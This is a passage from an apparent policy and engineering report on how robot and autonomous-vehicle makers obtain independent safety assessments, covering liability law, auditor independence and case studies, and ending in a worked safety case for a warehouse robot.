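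A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. However, a court must presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose evidence the court ordered, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The court must also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Claims about neural networks seem likely to be complex enough to meet that condition on difficulty quite often. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

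A certificate helps the maker show that it met the safety rules within the certificate's scope. The assessment file also gives the maker organised evidence to produce when a court asks for it. But certification is not a defence in itself. The Directive excuses a defect that results from following a legal requirement, which is much narrower than passing a voluntary test. The maker also cannot use a contract to shift its liability towards the injured person onto the assessor.

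The Directive lets a maker escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. An assessor's report can defeat it. If the report warned that the robot fails to detect kneeling people, the maker can hardly argue later that nobody could have known. A clean report helps the maker less, because one assessor may miss a defect that others could have discovered.

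American law treats compliance in a broadly similar way. In most states, a court can consider that a product met a safety standard but still find it defective. Workers' compensation usually prevents injured employees from suing their employer, so the robot's maker is an obvious party to sue.

Strict liability has a mixed effect on whether makers volunteer for outside validation. It gives makers a reason to look for hazards that could lead to claims, and an outside assessor may find some that their own engineers missed. But buyers have less reason to pay extra for a certificate if the maker will bear the cost of injuries anyway and can afford to. A start-up with one product and little cash might go bankrupt after a serious accident, so its customers and insurers still have reason to want evidence of safety in advance.

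### AV STEP: looser rules in exchange for an assessment

A regulator can also reward makers who volunteer. In January 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed a programme called AV STEP that would have done this for self-driving vehicles. It withdrew the proposal in June 2026.

American carmakers certify their own vehicles to federal safety standards, which contain no performance requirements for self-driving software, so a car that meets them can generally have such software without NHTSA's approval. The maker of a purpose-built robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals needs an exemption from the standards that assume a human driver. NHTSA's *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2024), a signed proposal, would offer these makers an exemption process designed for self-driving vehicles. Makers who needed no exemption could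 also join, but they would mainly gain a chance to demonstrate safety and openness to the public.

In return, applicants had to submit a summary report from an independent assessor. NHTSA (2025) listed nine aspects of the safety case that the assessor had to examine, but did not prescribe a format for the safety case. For example, the assessor had to check whether it identified the hazards comprehensively, whether it covered the full variety of situations just before a crash, and whether the software tools behind its performance claims were accurate. The assessor also had to examine how the company managed safety, including whether its leaders put deadlines first in ways that discouraged staff from reporting problems.

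Several rules were meant to stop applicants from manipulating the process. The assessor's fee could not depend on the result. The report had to mention any access restrictions that limited the assessment, and the applicant had to respond to every recommendation. Applicants also had to disclose other assessments they had started on the same subjects, including any they had abandoned, so that NHTSA could see whether they had shopped around for a favourable one.

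NHTSA said that even after all this, acceptance into the programme "would not be an assurance of safety". The agency believed existing test methods could not determine whether a self-driving system was safe. The assessment would instead show how rigorous the engineering had been.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), the carmakers' trade association, doubted that independent bodies were able to do the assessments and wanted companies to certify their own safety cases. It also asked NHTSA to override state rules for participants, which the proposal did not do. The National Safety Council objected that the programme was not mandatory, according to *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Crowell's account of the withdrawal.

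In its notice of withdrawal, NHTSA concluded that participation would be "sparse". The agency had wanted to oversee a large volume of self-driving operations, which it could not do through a voluntary programme that few companies joined. Crowell also reports that the notice mentioned concerns about the independent assessor, an "essential element" of the plan, and disagreement over the balance between federal and state rules. In its official summary, NHTSA also cites progress on its other self-driving initiatives.

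Those initiatives had made AV STEP much less attractive. In April 2025, NHTSA extended an exemption programme for research and demonstrations, previously limited to imports, to vehicles built in the United States. In June 2025 it sped up exemptions for commercial use by letting itself adjust the operating terms after approval, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The agency does not describe a compulsory outside assessment in either process. Zoox, a robotaxi company, then received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car, Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) reported at the end of July. A company has little reason to pay for an independent assessment if it can get an exemption without one.

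The episode is weaker evidence against independent assessment than it may seem. AV STEP never opened, so low participation was only a forecast, and it came largely from companies that wanted lighter rules. Their strongest complaint was about reporting. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wrote that the burdens of the "current reporting requirements" would outweigh the benefits for most potential applicants. NHTSA could have cut those requirements, which included quarterly data and reports of traffic offences, and kept the assessor. Politics may also have mattered, since one administration signed the proposal a month before leaving office and the next withdrew it.

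The idea of a safety case is still present in vehicle regulation. In the same week as the withdrawal, the United States voted for a United Nations regulation on self-driving systems. The draft that NHTSA had consulted on required manufacturers to submit a valid safety case.

A European robot regulator would have even less to offer than NHTSA did, because most robot makers can already self-declare. It could instead threaten to take that option away. VDMA's *A Trusted System, Finely Tuned* (2025), a position paper from the machine builders' association, suggests compulsory assessment by a notified body for companies that repeatedly sell unsafe products, even though VDMA otherwise wants less compulsory certification. Such assessment would reach some of the makers who never volunteer, but only after their machines had put people at risk.

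### Reasons to refuse

The obvious objection to volunteering is the fee. NHTSA estimated that an independent assessment for AV STEP would cost $800,000 on average, though it said such costs were largely unknown. It assumed that more than half of applicants would have had some kind of assessment anyway, so it attributed only $400,000 to the programme. Paperwork brought the average to $506,732 per application. A company that would not otherwise have had an assessment would have paid about $907,000, including paperwork.

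An updated assessment after a significant change would have cost another $100,000. The $800,000 comes to $5,000 per vehicle for a fleet of 160, but $20,000 per vehicle for a fleet of 40. A robot arm in a fenced cell should cost far less to assess than a car in city traffic, but its assessment cost per unit also falls as the fleet grows.

Industry figures need more caution. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a press release from a technology trade association, puts the saving from this year's change to the EU's machinery rules at up to €600,000 in the first year for a typical small or medium-sized company. It bases the figure on a 2025 report from the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute. The figure measures duplicated work under two sets of rules, not the price of having a robot certified.

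Delay can cost more than the fee. Suppose each robot would earn its maker €2,000 a month and an assessment postpones sales by three months. The maker then loses €6,000 on top of a €5,000 fee, and the share of makers who certify in the earlier example falls from 75% to 45%. The wait could grow if many makers volunteered at once. VDMA warns that there are few notified bodies for new fields such as AI, and says Germany is short of more than 150,000 scientists, engineers and other technical staff. It argues that more certification would draw engineers away from product development and from the authorities that police the market. VDMA's members would save money if lawmakers accepted this argument, but the shortage makes the concern plausible.

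Manufacturers also worry about leaks, because an assessor may need to see designs that a competitor would want. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation told NHTSA that the type, number and position of a vehicle's sensors are trade secrets before launch. A confidentiality agreement reduces this risk, but the manufacturer still has to trust the assessor's staff and computer systems.

Manufacturers may also fear that an assessor's report will be used as evidence against them. If the report lists twelve hazards and the manufacturer fixes ten, the other two may come up in court. Lawyers might reasonably advise a company not to order a report unless it is prepared to act on the findings. But a company that refuses an assessor can still have written evidence of hazards, because its own employees also write down warnings.

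A lawsuit against Figure AI, an American maker of humanoids, shows how such warnings can become public. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his allegation that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. He also alleges that the company dismissed several of his proposals because it wanted to get a humanoid to market quickly.

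Gruendel, a former Figure engineer, says he warned executives that the company's robots could fracture a human skull (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*). His complaint also describes a malfunctioning robot that cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. Investors had valued Figure at $39 billion two months before he sued.

Figure denies the claims, says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and has promised to fight the case, according to The Rundown Robotics. The allegations remain unproven, since none of these accounts mentions a court ruling on them.

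Gruendel also says that Figure asked him to prepare a safety roadmap for investors. Whoever is right about the dismissal, investors who rely on such a document depend on what the company's staff are free to write. An outside assessor would give investors a second source. Figure could not fire that assessor as it fired Gruendel, although any manufacturer can choose a more agreeable assessor next time.

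Finally, the standards may not fit the product. According to EU figures for 2024 cited by VDMA, a harmonised standard took about six years on average: 1.7 years to request, 3.2 to write and 1.2 to publish. A humanoid maker may release several generations of robot in that time. If it volunteers early, its assessor has to apply standards written for robot arms and carts.

The maker could have only the familiar parts certified now, such as the battery, the emergency-stop circuit and the scanner, rather than wait for ISO 25785-1, the unfinished standard for balancing robots. This costs less and is still useful to a buyer, as long as the sales brochure does not claim that the whole robot is certified safe.

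## Choosing an assessor and keeping it independent

A robot's maker usually chooses and pays the outside assessor, whether the assessment is voluntary or required by law. An assessor that refuses a certificate may therefore lose a customer. Laws and accreditation standards impose written duties to control this conflict of interest, but evidence from other industries suggests that such duties achieve little unless somebody checks the assessor's work.

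### What to check before signing a contract

An assessor's accreditation has to cover the exact work the maker needs. Product certifiers work under ISO/IEC 17065, testing laboratories under ISO/IEC 17025 and inspection bodies under ISO/IEC 17020. The standards and methods covered are listed in a separate document, the scope, which can change often. For example, ANAB, an American accreditation body, accredited the testing work of exida, a functional safety company. The *Certificate of Accreditation* (2026) is valid only with the current scope, which was then in its fifteenth version. A maker that needs an assessment to ISO 13849 should look for that standard in the current scope.

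A maker choosing an inspection body should also ask how independent it is. NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), a guide from Australia's accreditation body, describes two classes of inspection body in the new edition of the standard. A Type A body takes no part in designing, making, supplying, buying or maintaining the items it inspects or similar competing items, and does not belong to a company that does. Any other body is "Type non-A" and must keep its inspection work separate from its other activities. One body can be Type A for some inspections and non-A for others, so the maker should ask which type it would be for the specific job.

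An assessor's competence with learned components is harder to establish because few assessors have a long record with them. The maker can ask who will do the work, which neural networks they have assessed, and how they would discover that test images had leaked into the training data. It could also give each candidate a person detector with a known weakness, such as failing to detect people who are kneeling, and see whether the candidate's proposed tests would expose it.

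The assessor should not have worked as a consultant on the same product. If its engineers suggested how to arrange the safety controller, they would later be judging their own idea. They can explain why a test failed, but they should leave the redesign to the maker. The Environment Audit Rules of India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) apply the same principle to pollution by barring auditors from auditing projects whose environmental impact assessments they prepared.

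Those rules also let auditors enter premises, take samples and obtain documents when a public authority has assigned the audit. A private assessor has only the access its contract provides. For a robot, the contract should provide access to failed test runs, incident reports and training data, and the right to pick units from the production line or buy them on the open market.

A maker that fails a voluntary inspection can try another inspection body without telling anyone. Under ISO/IEC 17020, as NATA explains, what an inspection body learns is confidential unless the client publishes it, agrees to its release or the law requires disclosure. The contract can keep a refusal from being hidden by letting the assessor confirm to anyone who asks that it has refused or withdrawn a certificate, without giving the technical reasons.

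The assessor needs enough insurance or reserves to pay for its mistakes. The 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 requires inspection bodies to estimate their potential liabilities and set their insurance or reserves to match. The maker should ask whether the policy covers software and claims by injured third parties, and whether the contract caps what the assessor would owe.

### The duties in Article 30

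Notified bodies have stricter duties under Article 30 of the European Union's Machinery Regulation and must be independent of the organisation and the product they assess. Their top managers and assessors cannot design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the products they assess. They must also avoid any activity that could compromise their judgement, particularly consultancy. A body that belongs to a trade association can still qualify if it demonstrates that it is independent and has no conflict of interest.

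The body also needs suitable staff for each procedure and kind of product it covers. It must protect trade secrets, and it must carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability or does the assessment itself.

EU rules forbid tying the pay of top managers and assessors to the results of assessments or to how many they carry out. ISO/IEC 17020 only forbids paying inspectors in a way that influences results. The EU's ban on paying by volume is useful because an assessor who earned a €1,000 bonus for each finished file, whatever the result, would earn more from twenty shallow reviews than from ten thorough ones.

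However, the rule applies to salaries, not to the notified body's income. The body still earns a fee for each robot it assesses, and even assessors on fixed salaries know that a manufacturer they refuse may take its later models elsewhere.

The Regulation has some defences against shopping around. A maker that applies for type-examination must declare that it has not applied to another notified body for the same product. A notified body must report every refusal or withdrawal to the national authority that supervises it, and share relevant information about negative results with other bodies that assess the same kind of product. The authority can suspend or withdraw a body's status, and the Commission must investigate doubts about its competence. These measures deal well with a maker that has been refused, but they do much less about an assessor that never refuses anyone, because it has no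 negative results to share.

### The trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on this conflict comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a randomised trial with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010, which they report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The sample was 473 industrial plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat.

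Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors since 1996. As safeguards, auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row and risked losing their licence for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

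The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, which covered the average cost and left a small margin.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Auditors knew that these "back-checks" could happen.
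- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The researchers also ordered back-checks at some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors had placed 73% of the plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% in the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits.

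The new arrangements reduced such false reports by about 80%, though auditors still reported too many plants as just under the particulate limit. Audit firms that worked in both groups at once reported higher pollution at the plants with the new arrangements, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot alone explain the improvement.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction came from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, where the regulator's penalties were harshest. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also contributed to the result. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated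 reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise it separately.

Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015, using software that leaves neither the regulator nor the auditor any choice. Companies now pay a fixed price for each audit. India's national rules of 2025 also prescribe random assignment, but they leave fees to later guidelines and still mention audits that a project's owner assigns.

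### What carries over to robots

The most useful finding for robots is how the firms that worked in both groups behaved. It suggests that choosing a reputable assessor is not enough if the assessor depends on the maker for its next contract. The effect is probably not the same size for robots, because Gujarat's auditors sold reports for less than the measurements cost, whereas a large European certifier has a valuable reputation to protect.

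Back-checks would work well for anything a second laboratory can remeasure, such as an arm's stopping time or how often a detector misses people in a fixed set of scenes. They are less suited to judgements, such as whether a safety case has considered every serious hazard, because two competent assessors can honestly disagree.

Back-checks also work better when each assessor produces many results. If every result has an independent 20% chance of a back-check, the chance that at least one of n false results gets checked is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. That chance is 89% for ten false results but only 36% for two. A notified body may assess only a few learned detectors a year, so a supervisor should repeat several measurements from each assessment or increase the share it checks. The cost need not be high. If repeating the main measurements costs €30,000 and happens in one assessment out of five, it adds an average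 of €6,000 to a €300,000 bill.

Random assignment needs a large enough pool of competent assessors, and there isn't yet one for learned components. A scheme with four suitable bodies could still pick one at random after excluding any with a conflict of interest. Gujarat's plants cut their pollution partly because the regulator punished bad readings. A robot maker will respond to an honest report only if it loses sales or its certificate when the report is bad.

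### PIP: an inspector that missed the fraud

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold nearly a million breast implants between 2001 and 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP*. To save money, it filled implants with a home-made gel instead of the approved silicone. TÜV Rheinland, PIP's notified body, made 13 checks at PIP's premises between October 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach. France's medicines agency exposed the fraud with an inspection in March 2010.

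PIP had appointed TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system, which meant examining how the company organised design and production, not cutting open implants. During the annual audits, PIP hid the gel it really used. A French appeal court found that PIP had bought far too little gel from its only authorised supplier for the number of implants it made (court statement, justice.fr, 2021). In the court's view, this mismatch called for unannounced inspections, which would have exposed the deception.

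Courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland should have looked for the fraud. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued it for €40,000, arguing that checking delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud (Brick Court Chambers summarises the case). In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. It had to act only if there was evidence that a device might not comply. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim.

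French courts eventually took a stricter view. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court overturned that judgment, and France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, sent the case to Paris for a new hearing in 2018 (Cour d'appel de Paris (2021)). TÜV Rheinland objected that a later French ruling against it contradicted the European judgment and a January 2021 decision by the appeal court in Versailles, Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP* reports. In May 2023 the Cour de cassation definitively confirmed that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties of control, care and vigilance, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*.

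About 30,000 French women had PIP implants. If each had claimed as much as Schmitt, the total would have been €1.2 billion, and PIP was insolvent. The amount of an assessor's liability cover therefore matters a great deal.

A robot maker that chooses full quality assurance for a learned safety function could repeat the deception with software, by showing the assessor one version of a person detector and shipping a cheaper one that runs on a slower chip. To catch this, the assessor can buy a robot anonymously and compare a digital fingerprint of its software with that of the approved version. The Machinery Regulation permits unannounced visits but does not require them. EU law on medical devices now requires at least one every five years.

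### The 737 MAX: inspectors on the maker's payroll

TÜV Rheinland was an outsider that saw too little, whereas in the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, the people who saw the problem worked for the manufacturer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated part of its certification work to employees of aircraft makers, who act on its behalf while the company pays them. This gives the agency expertise it could not easily hire.

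The MAX had a new automatic function, MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and false readings from that sensor contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. During development, Boeing had increased the distance MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser in one activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The US transportation department's inspector general later found that key FAA certification engineers had not known about the change.

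In 2020, the US House transportation committee published an investigation that described how delegation had failed. In a simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of this result but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the respondents doing delegated work perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

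Congress kept the FAA's delegation system but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who do delegated work, and companies face penalties for interfering with them. Like the FAA, robot regulators may be tempted to delegate because few people outside the manufacturers understand the newest control software.

### NVIDIA's inspection lab

NVIDIA, the American chip company, runs an inspection body for products that contain its own technology. Its Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab has more than 40 member companies, including Boston Dynamics and Agility Robotics. A robot maker that builds on NVIDIA's safety platform can ask the lab to check whether it has integrated the platform correctly. The lab issues an inspection certificate, which NVIDIA says the maker then takes to an outside certifier, such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions, for the certification itself.

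ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) classes NVIDIA's lab as a "Type C (second party) body" under the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020. A Type C body's organisation is also involved in designing, making or supplying the items inspected, or similar ones, and the body may inspect for outside customers. "Second party" normally means someone with a buyer's interest, but NVIDIA's interest is a supplier's. The certificate expires on 2 January 2027. Under the 2026 edition of the standard, the lab would be Type non-A.

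The arrangement has advantages. NVIDIA knows better than anyone how its chips can fail and what conditions robot makers must meet when using them. An outside assessor might need months to learn as much, and could still miss an error in how a robot handles the chip's fault signals. NVIDIA also has a reason to be strict, because an accident involving its safety platform would damage its reputation with all its other customers. Certifiers may also use NVIDIA's findings. European Accreditation, which brings together Europe's accreditation bodies, accepts inspections by non-independent bodies within a certification scheme, as long as a third party does the certification.

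NVIDIA sells hardware to the companies it inspects, and a refusal could delay the sale of thousands of its chips. The lab also mostly checks robots against NVIDIA's requirements. For robots, its scope refers to an NVIDIA application note based on IEC 61508 and ISO 13849, and NVIDIA provides its note on using the platform for safety only under a confidentiality agreement. An inspector who found an error in the note would have to report a fault in their employer's product. Outside bodies examine the platform separately. NVIDIA (2026) said in its launch announcement that, in June 2026, TÜV Rheinland was inspecting the robot hardware and software for "certification readiness".

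The inspections are also narrower than the lab's name implies. Every line of the scope lists document review as the method, so the accreditation does not cover tests in which someone walks in front of a robot. For AI in safety functions, the scope lists two publications. ISO/PAS 8800 was written for road vehicles, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report that the scope marks as informative. Neither sets a threshold that a robot's learned person detector must meet to pass.

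The publicity makes the lab sound more independent than it is. ANAB (2026) announced the accreditation under a headline about "advancing independent assurance" and did not mention that the lab is a Type C body. ANAB is independent of NVIDIA and has confirmed that the lab meets the standard's rules on competence and impartiality, but those rules allow such a body to belong to a supplier.

On balance, the lab is a sensible way to find integration errors early, provided that the final certifier does not accept its conclusions unchecked. But six certifiers already recognise the lab as part of their process, and NVIDIA promises its partners that they will not have to re-evaluate the platform from scratch. A certifier that repeated too much of the work might lose those partners to a competitor. The certifiers could agree to recheck a random fifth of the lab's findings, as the engineering colleges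 did in Gujarat, and publish how often they disagreed with the lab. Agility plans to have the lab inspect the safety software and AI components of Digit, so the robot's buyers should ask which parts the final certifier examined itself.

### Who could pay

Makers pay for most assessments today, but buyers, insurers, an industry fund or the state could do so instead.

| Who pays | Main advantage | Main problem |
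|---|---|---|
| Maker | Can order an assessment whenever it needs one | Can reward a lenient assessor with more work |
| Buyer | Wants to know about dangers to its own staff | Other buyers benefit without paying |
| Insurer | Loses money if the assessor misses a danger | Has little interest in harm it does not cover |
| Industry fund | Can assign assessors and share the cost | Large makers may control it or stay out |
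| State | Does not depend on makers for income | May lack experts and delegate the work to makers |

Evidence from credit ratings supports having someone other than the company under review pay the assessor. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. A buyer ordering a thousand robots could afford to commission its own assessment, but a shop buying one cleaning robot could not.

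An industry fund could help small makers most. Suppose its members need 20 assessments a year at €300,000 each and sell 12,000 robots between them. A levy of €500 per robot would cover the €6 million cost. A maker that sells 20 robots would pay €10,000 instead of €300,000 for an assessment. But a maker that sells 6,000 would pay €3 million, even if it needed only two assessments worth €600,000. It would probably stay out unless the law or its customers required it to join, and the levy would then have to rise for everyone else.

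Since 2015, Gujarat has avoided that problem by having each plant pay a fixed price for its own audit without letting it choose the auditor. Under such a scheme, small robot makers would still pay the full price of an assessment, but the assessor would no longer need to please them. Who pays therefore seems to matter less than who selects the assessor and whether anyone checks its results.

A maker can adopt part of this system without waiting for a regulator. It could let its largest customer or its insurer pick the assessor from a list of qualified bodies. The maker could also pay the whole fee in advance and set aside money for a second laboratory to repeat measurements that the customer selects.

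## Building the safety case and having it examined

A robot's safety case usually combines calculated failure rates for conventional components with test results for learned ones. Manufacturers can afford only enough testing to support modest claims about the learned components, so they have good reason to make safety depend on those components as little as possible.

A hypothetical warehouse robot illustrates the process of building and examining a safety case. Its wheeled base drives at up to 1.0 metre a second with the arm folded. At a shelf, it parks, unfolds the arm and picks items, moving the arm at no more than 0.25 metres a second. Laser scanners just above the floor check for legs on all sides, and a neural network checks camera images for people. A separate safety controller can stop the wheels and the arm regardless of commands from the other software.

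### From hazards to performance levels

The maker starts by listing the ways the robot could hurt someone. Gleirscher and colleagues describe a 1986 scheme that divides these hazards into impact hazards, such as an arm that swings beyond its planned area, and trapping hazards, in which the robot pins a worker against a wall or machine. To find them, a team can take each function of the robot and ask what would happen if it did too much or too little, or acted too late. For example, a base that brakes too late may hit someone or pin their leg against a rack. The quality of the analysis depends on the people doing it, so the team should include somebody who works in a warehouse.

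The list should also cover what the robot does after it touches someone. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotaxi in San Francisco that dragged a pedestrian because its software misread the situation and pulled over instead of staying still.

The team then chooses a safety function for each hazard. It uses ISO 13849 to set the required performance level, based on how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they can usually avoid the harm.

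| Hazard | Safety function | Injury | Exposure | Avoidable? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base hits a person | Stop when the scanners see someone ahead | Serious | Frequent | Usually | d |
| Base pins a person against a rack | Stop on contact, restart only by hand | Serious | Frequent | Usually | d |
| Base drives too fast to stop in time | Speed limit | Serious | Frequent | Usually | d |
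| Arm hits a person standing in the aisle | Stop when the scanners see someone nearby | Serious | Frequent | Usually | d |
| Arm hits a person leaning over a pallet that hides their legs | Stop when the network sees someone | Serious | Rare | Usually | c |

The last function needs only level c because workers seldom lean over a pallet beside the robot, and the arm is slow enough for most of them to pull back. If the arm were fast, they usually could not pull back in time, so the function would need level d.

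No single standard covers the whole of a robot that has an arm on a mobile base. ISO 10218-2, *Robotics* (2025), sets performance requirements for safety functions in an annex, but it excludes hazards created by the base's movement. The maker needs another standard for the base, such as ISO 3691-4 for driverless industrial trucks.

### How much distance the robot needs

The robot has to stop before a person can reach the moving parts. Annex L of ISO 10218-2 now sets this separation distance as a binding requirement. The 2025 edition took over most of an earlier technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, as Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) applies the specification's formula to a small arm. In words, it is:

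distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's stopping distance + allowances

Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres a second, the robot drives at 1.0, the scanners and controller react in 0.1 seconds, and the brakes take another 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres. The allowances come to 0.2 metres: 0.1 for how far a body part can pass the edge of the detection zone unnoticed, and 0.05 each for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. The distance is then

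1.6 × 0.4 + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 metres.

The allowances are the easiest part to get wrong. An allowance of 0.1 metres for an unnoticed body part is defensible while the arm is folded, because the scanners look directly for the legs that the base could hit. Once the arm unfolds, a worker can bend over the scanners' beam and put a hand near the gripper while both feet are still outside the zone. For reaching over a horizontal detection zone in this way, DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from the German accident insurers, gives 1.2 metres. The distance from the nearest point that the arm can reach is then

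1.6 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.0375 + 1.2 + 0.1 ≈ 2.0 metres.

The arm moves at a quarter of the base's speed but needs almost twice the distance, because most of that distance allows for the person's own movement and reach.

The distance also depends on how fast people are assumed to move and how well the brakes work. The study of the small arm assumed that people move at no more than 0.8 metres a second, given the size of the workspace. In the warehouse this would cut the distance from 1.09 metres to 0.77, but DGUV keeps to 1.6 metres a second even for modern camera systems. If worn brakes took 0.5 seconds and 0.25 metres to stop the base, the distance would rise to 1.51 metres. The current edition of ISO 13855, the standard on positioning protective devices, has a supplement for brakes that weaken. It also includes a calculation for mobile machines that people may approach from an unknown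 direction, according to BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2024).

Makers have a commercial reason to want shorter distances between robots and people. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) simulated an arm working near a person in runs of 15,000 seconds. With a standard controller, which slows or halts the arm when someone comes close, the arm completed 41 laps of its task. With a controller that predicted the person's movement and let the arm dodge, it completed 994, although it strayed from its planned path. The prediction depends on data about how the person is moving, which the experimental system got from camera software that tracks 18 points on the body. Getting more work out of a robot can therefore make its safety depend more on learned software.

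### What calculation and testing can show

Engineers can show level d for the scanner-controlled stop by adding up the failure rates of the parts in the chain. Suppose that in ten million hours the scanner fails dangerously 0.8 times, the controller 0.1 times, and the brakes and motor drives together 2 times. The total is 2.9, below the limit of 10. Makers of industrial robots now have to supply such figures. Hartmann and colleagues found that the 2025 edition of Part 1 requires a full technical specification of every safety function, while the 2011 edition required only general information.

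Failure-rate figures also matter more than before. ISO 10218 used to require a redundant design, in which a single fault does not disable the safety function. According to *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by the automation supplier KEBA, redundancy is no longer mandatory if the failure rate is low enough.

Testing alone would take far longer. As calculated earlier, 95% confidence in level d requires about three million hours without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 200 robots, each running 5,000 hours a year, would need three years. If one dangerous failure occurred, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 million hours, or nearly five years.

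For the neural network, a more practical measure is how often it misses an approaching person. If it misses a share p of approaches, the chance that it misses none in n approaches is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1 in 1,000, this chance falls to 5% at about 3,000 approaches. Staging that many takes 100 hours at two minutes each.

A miss rate of 1 in 1,000 would be far too high for the main protective stop. If people cross the robot's path twice an hour, the network would miss someone every 500 hours, 2,000 times as often as level d allows. But if someone leans over a pallet beside the robot only once every 500 hours, the network would miss one person every 500,000 hours, or two per million hours, which is within level c's range of one to three dangerous failures per million hours.

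The calculation shows only that the risk is of a similar size. It does not qualify the network for level c, because the standard's figures describe failures of the control system, and a network can fail to detect a person even when every chip is working.

The 3,000 approaches also have to be independent. If ten volunteers each walk up 300 times in the same clothes, the network may recognise all ten every time and still miss one person in ten in the wider population. In the worst case, the test amounts to ten observations, which rule out only miss rates above about 26%. Rare situations also leave few observations. If 60 of the 3,000 approaches involve someone wearing a hood, a perfect score on those 60 shows only that the network misses fewer than about 5% of people in hoods.

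### The argument as a claim tree

The maker can now connect the claims, evidence and assumptions of use:

- **Claim 1:** In warehouses that meet the stated conditions, the robot's risk of injuring someone is acceptably low.
  - **Claim 1.1:** The hazard list is complete enough.
    - *Evidence:* records of the hazard analysis, accident reports from similar robots.
  - **Claim 1.2:** When driving, the base stops before it hits a person.
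    - *Evidence:* measured stopping times, a scanner range above 1.09 metres, failure rates for the whole chain, tests of the speed limit.
    - *Assumption:* the floor is dry and level, and people walk.
  - **Claim 1.3:** If the base does touch someone, it stops and does not move again by itself.
    - *Evidence:* contact tests, restart tests.
  - **Claim 1.4:** When picking, the arm stops before it hits a person.
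    - **Claim 1.4.1:** This holds if the scanners can see the person's legs.
      - *Evidence:* a scanner range above 2.0 metres, failure rates for the chain.
    - **Claim 1.4.2:** If a pallet hides the legs, the network misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 approaches.
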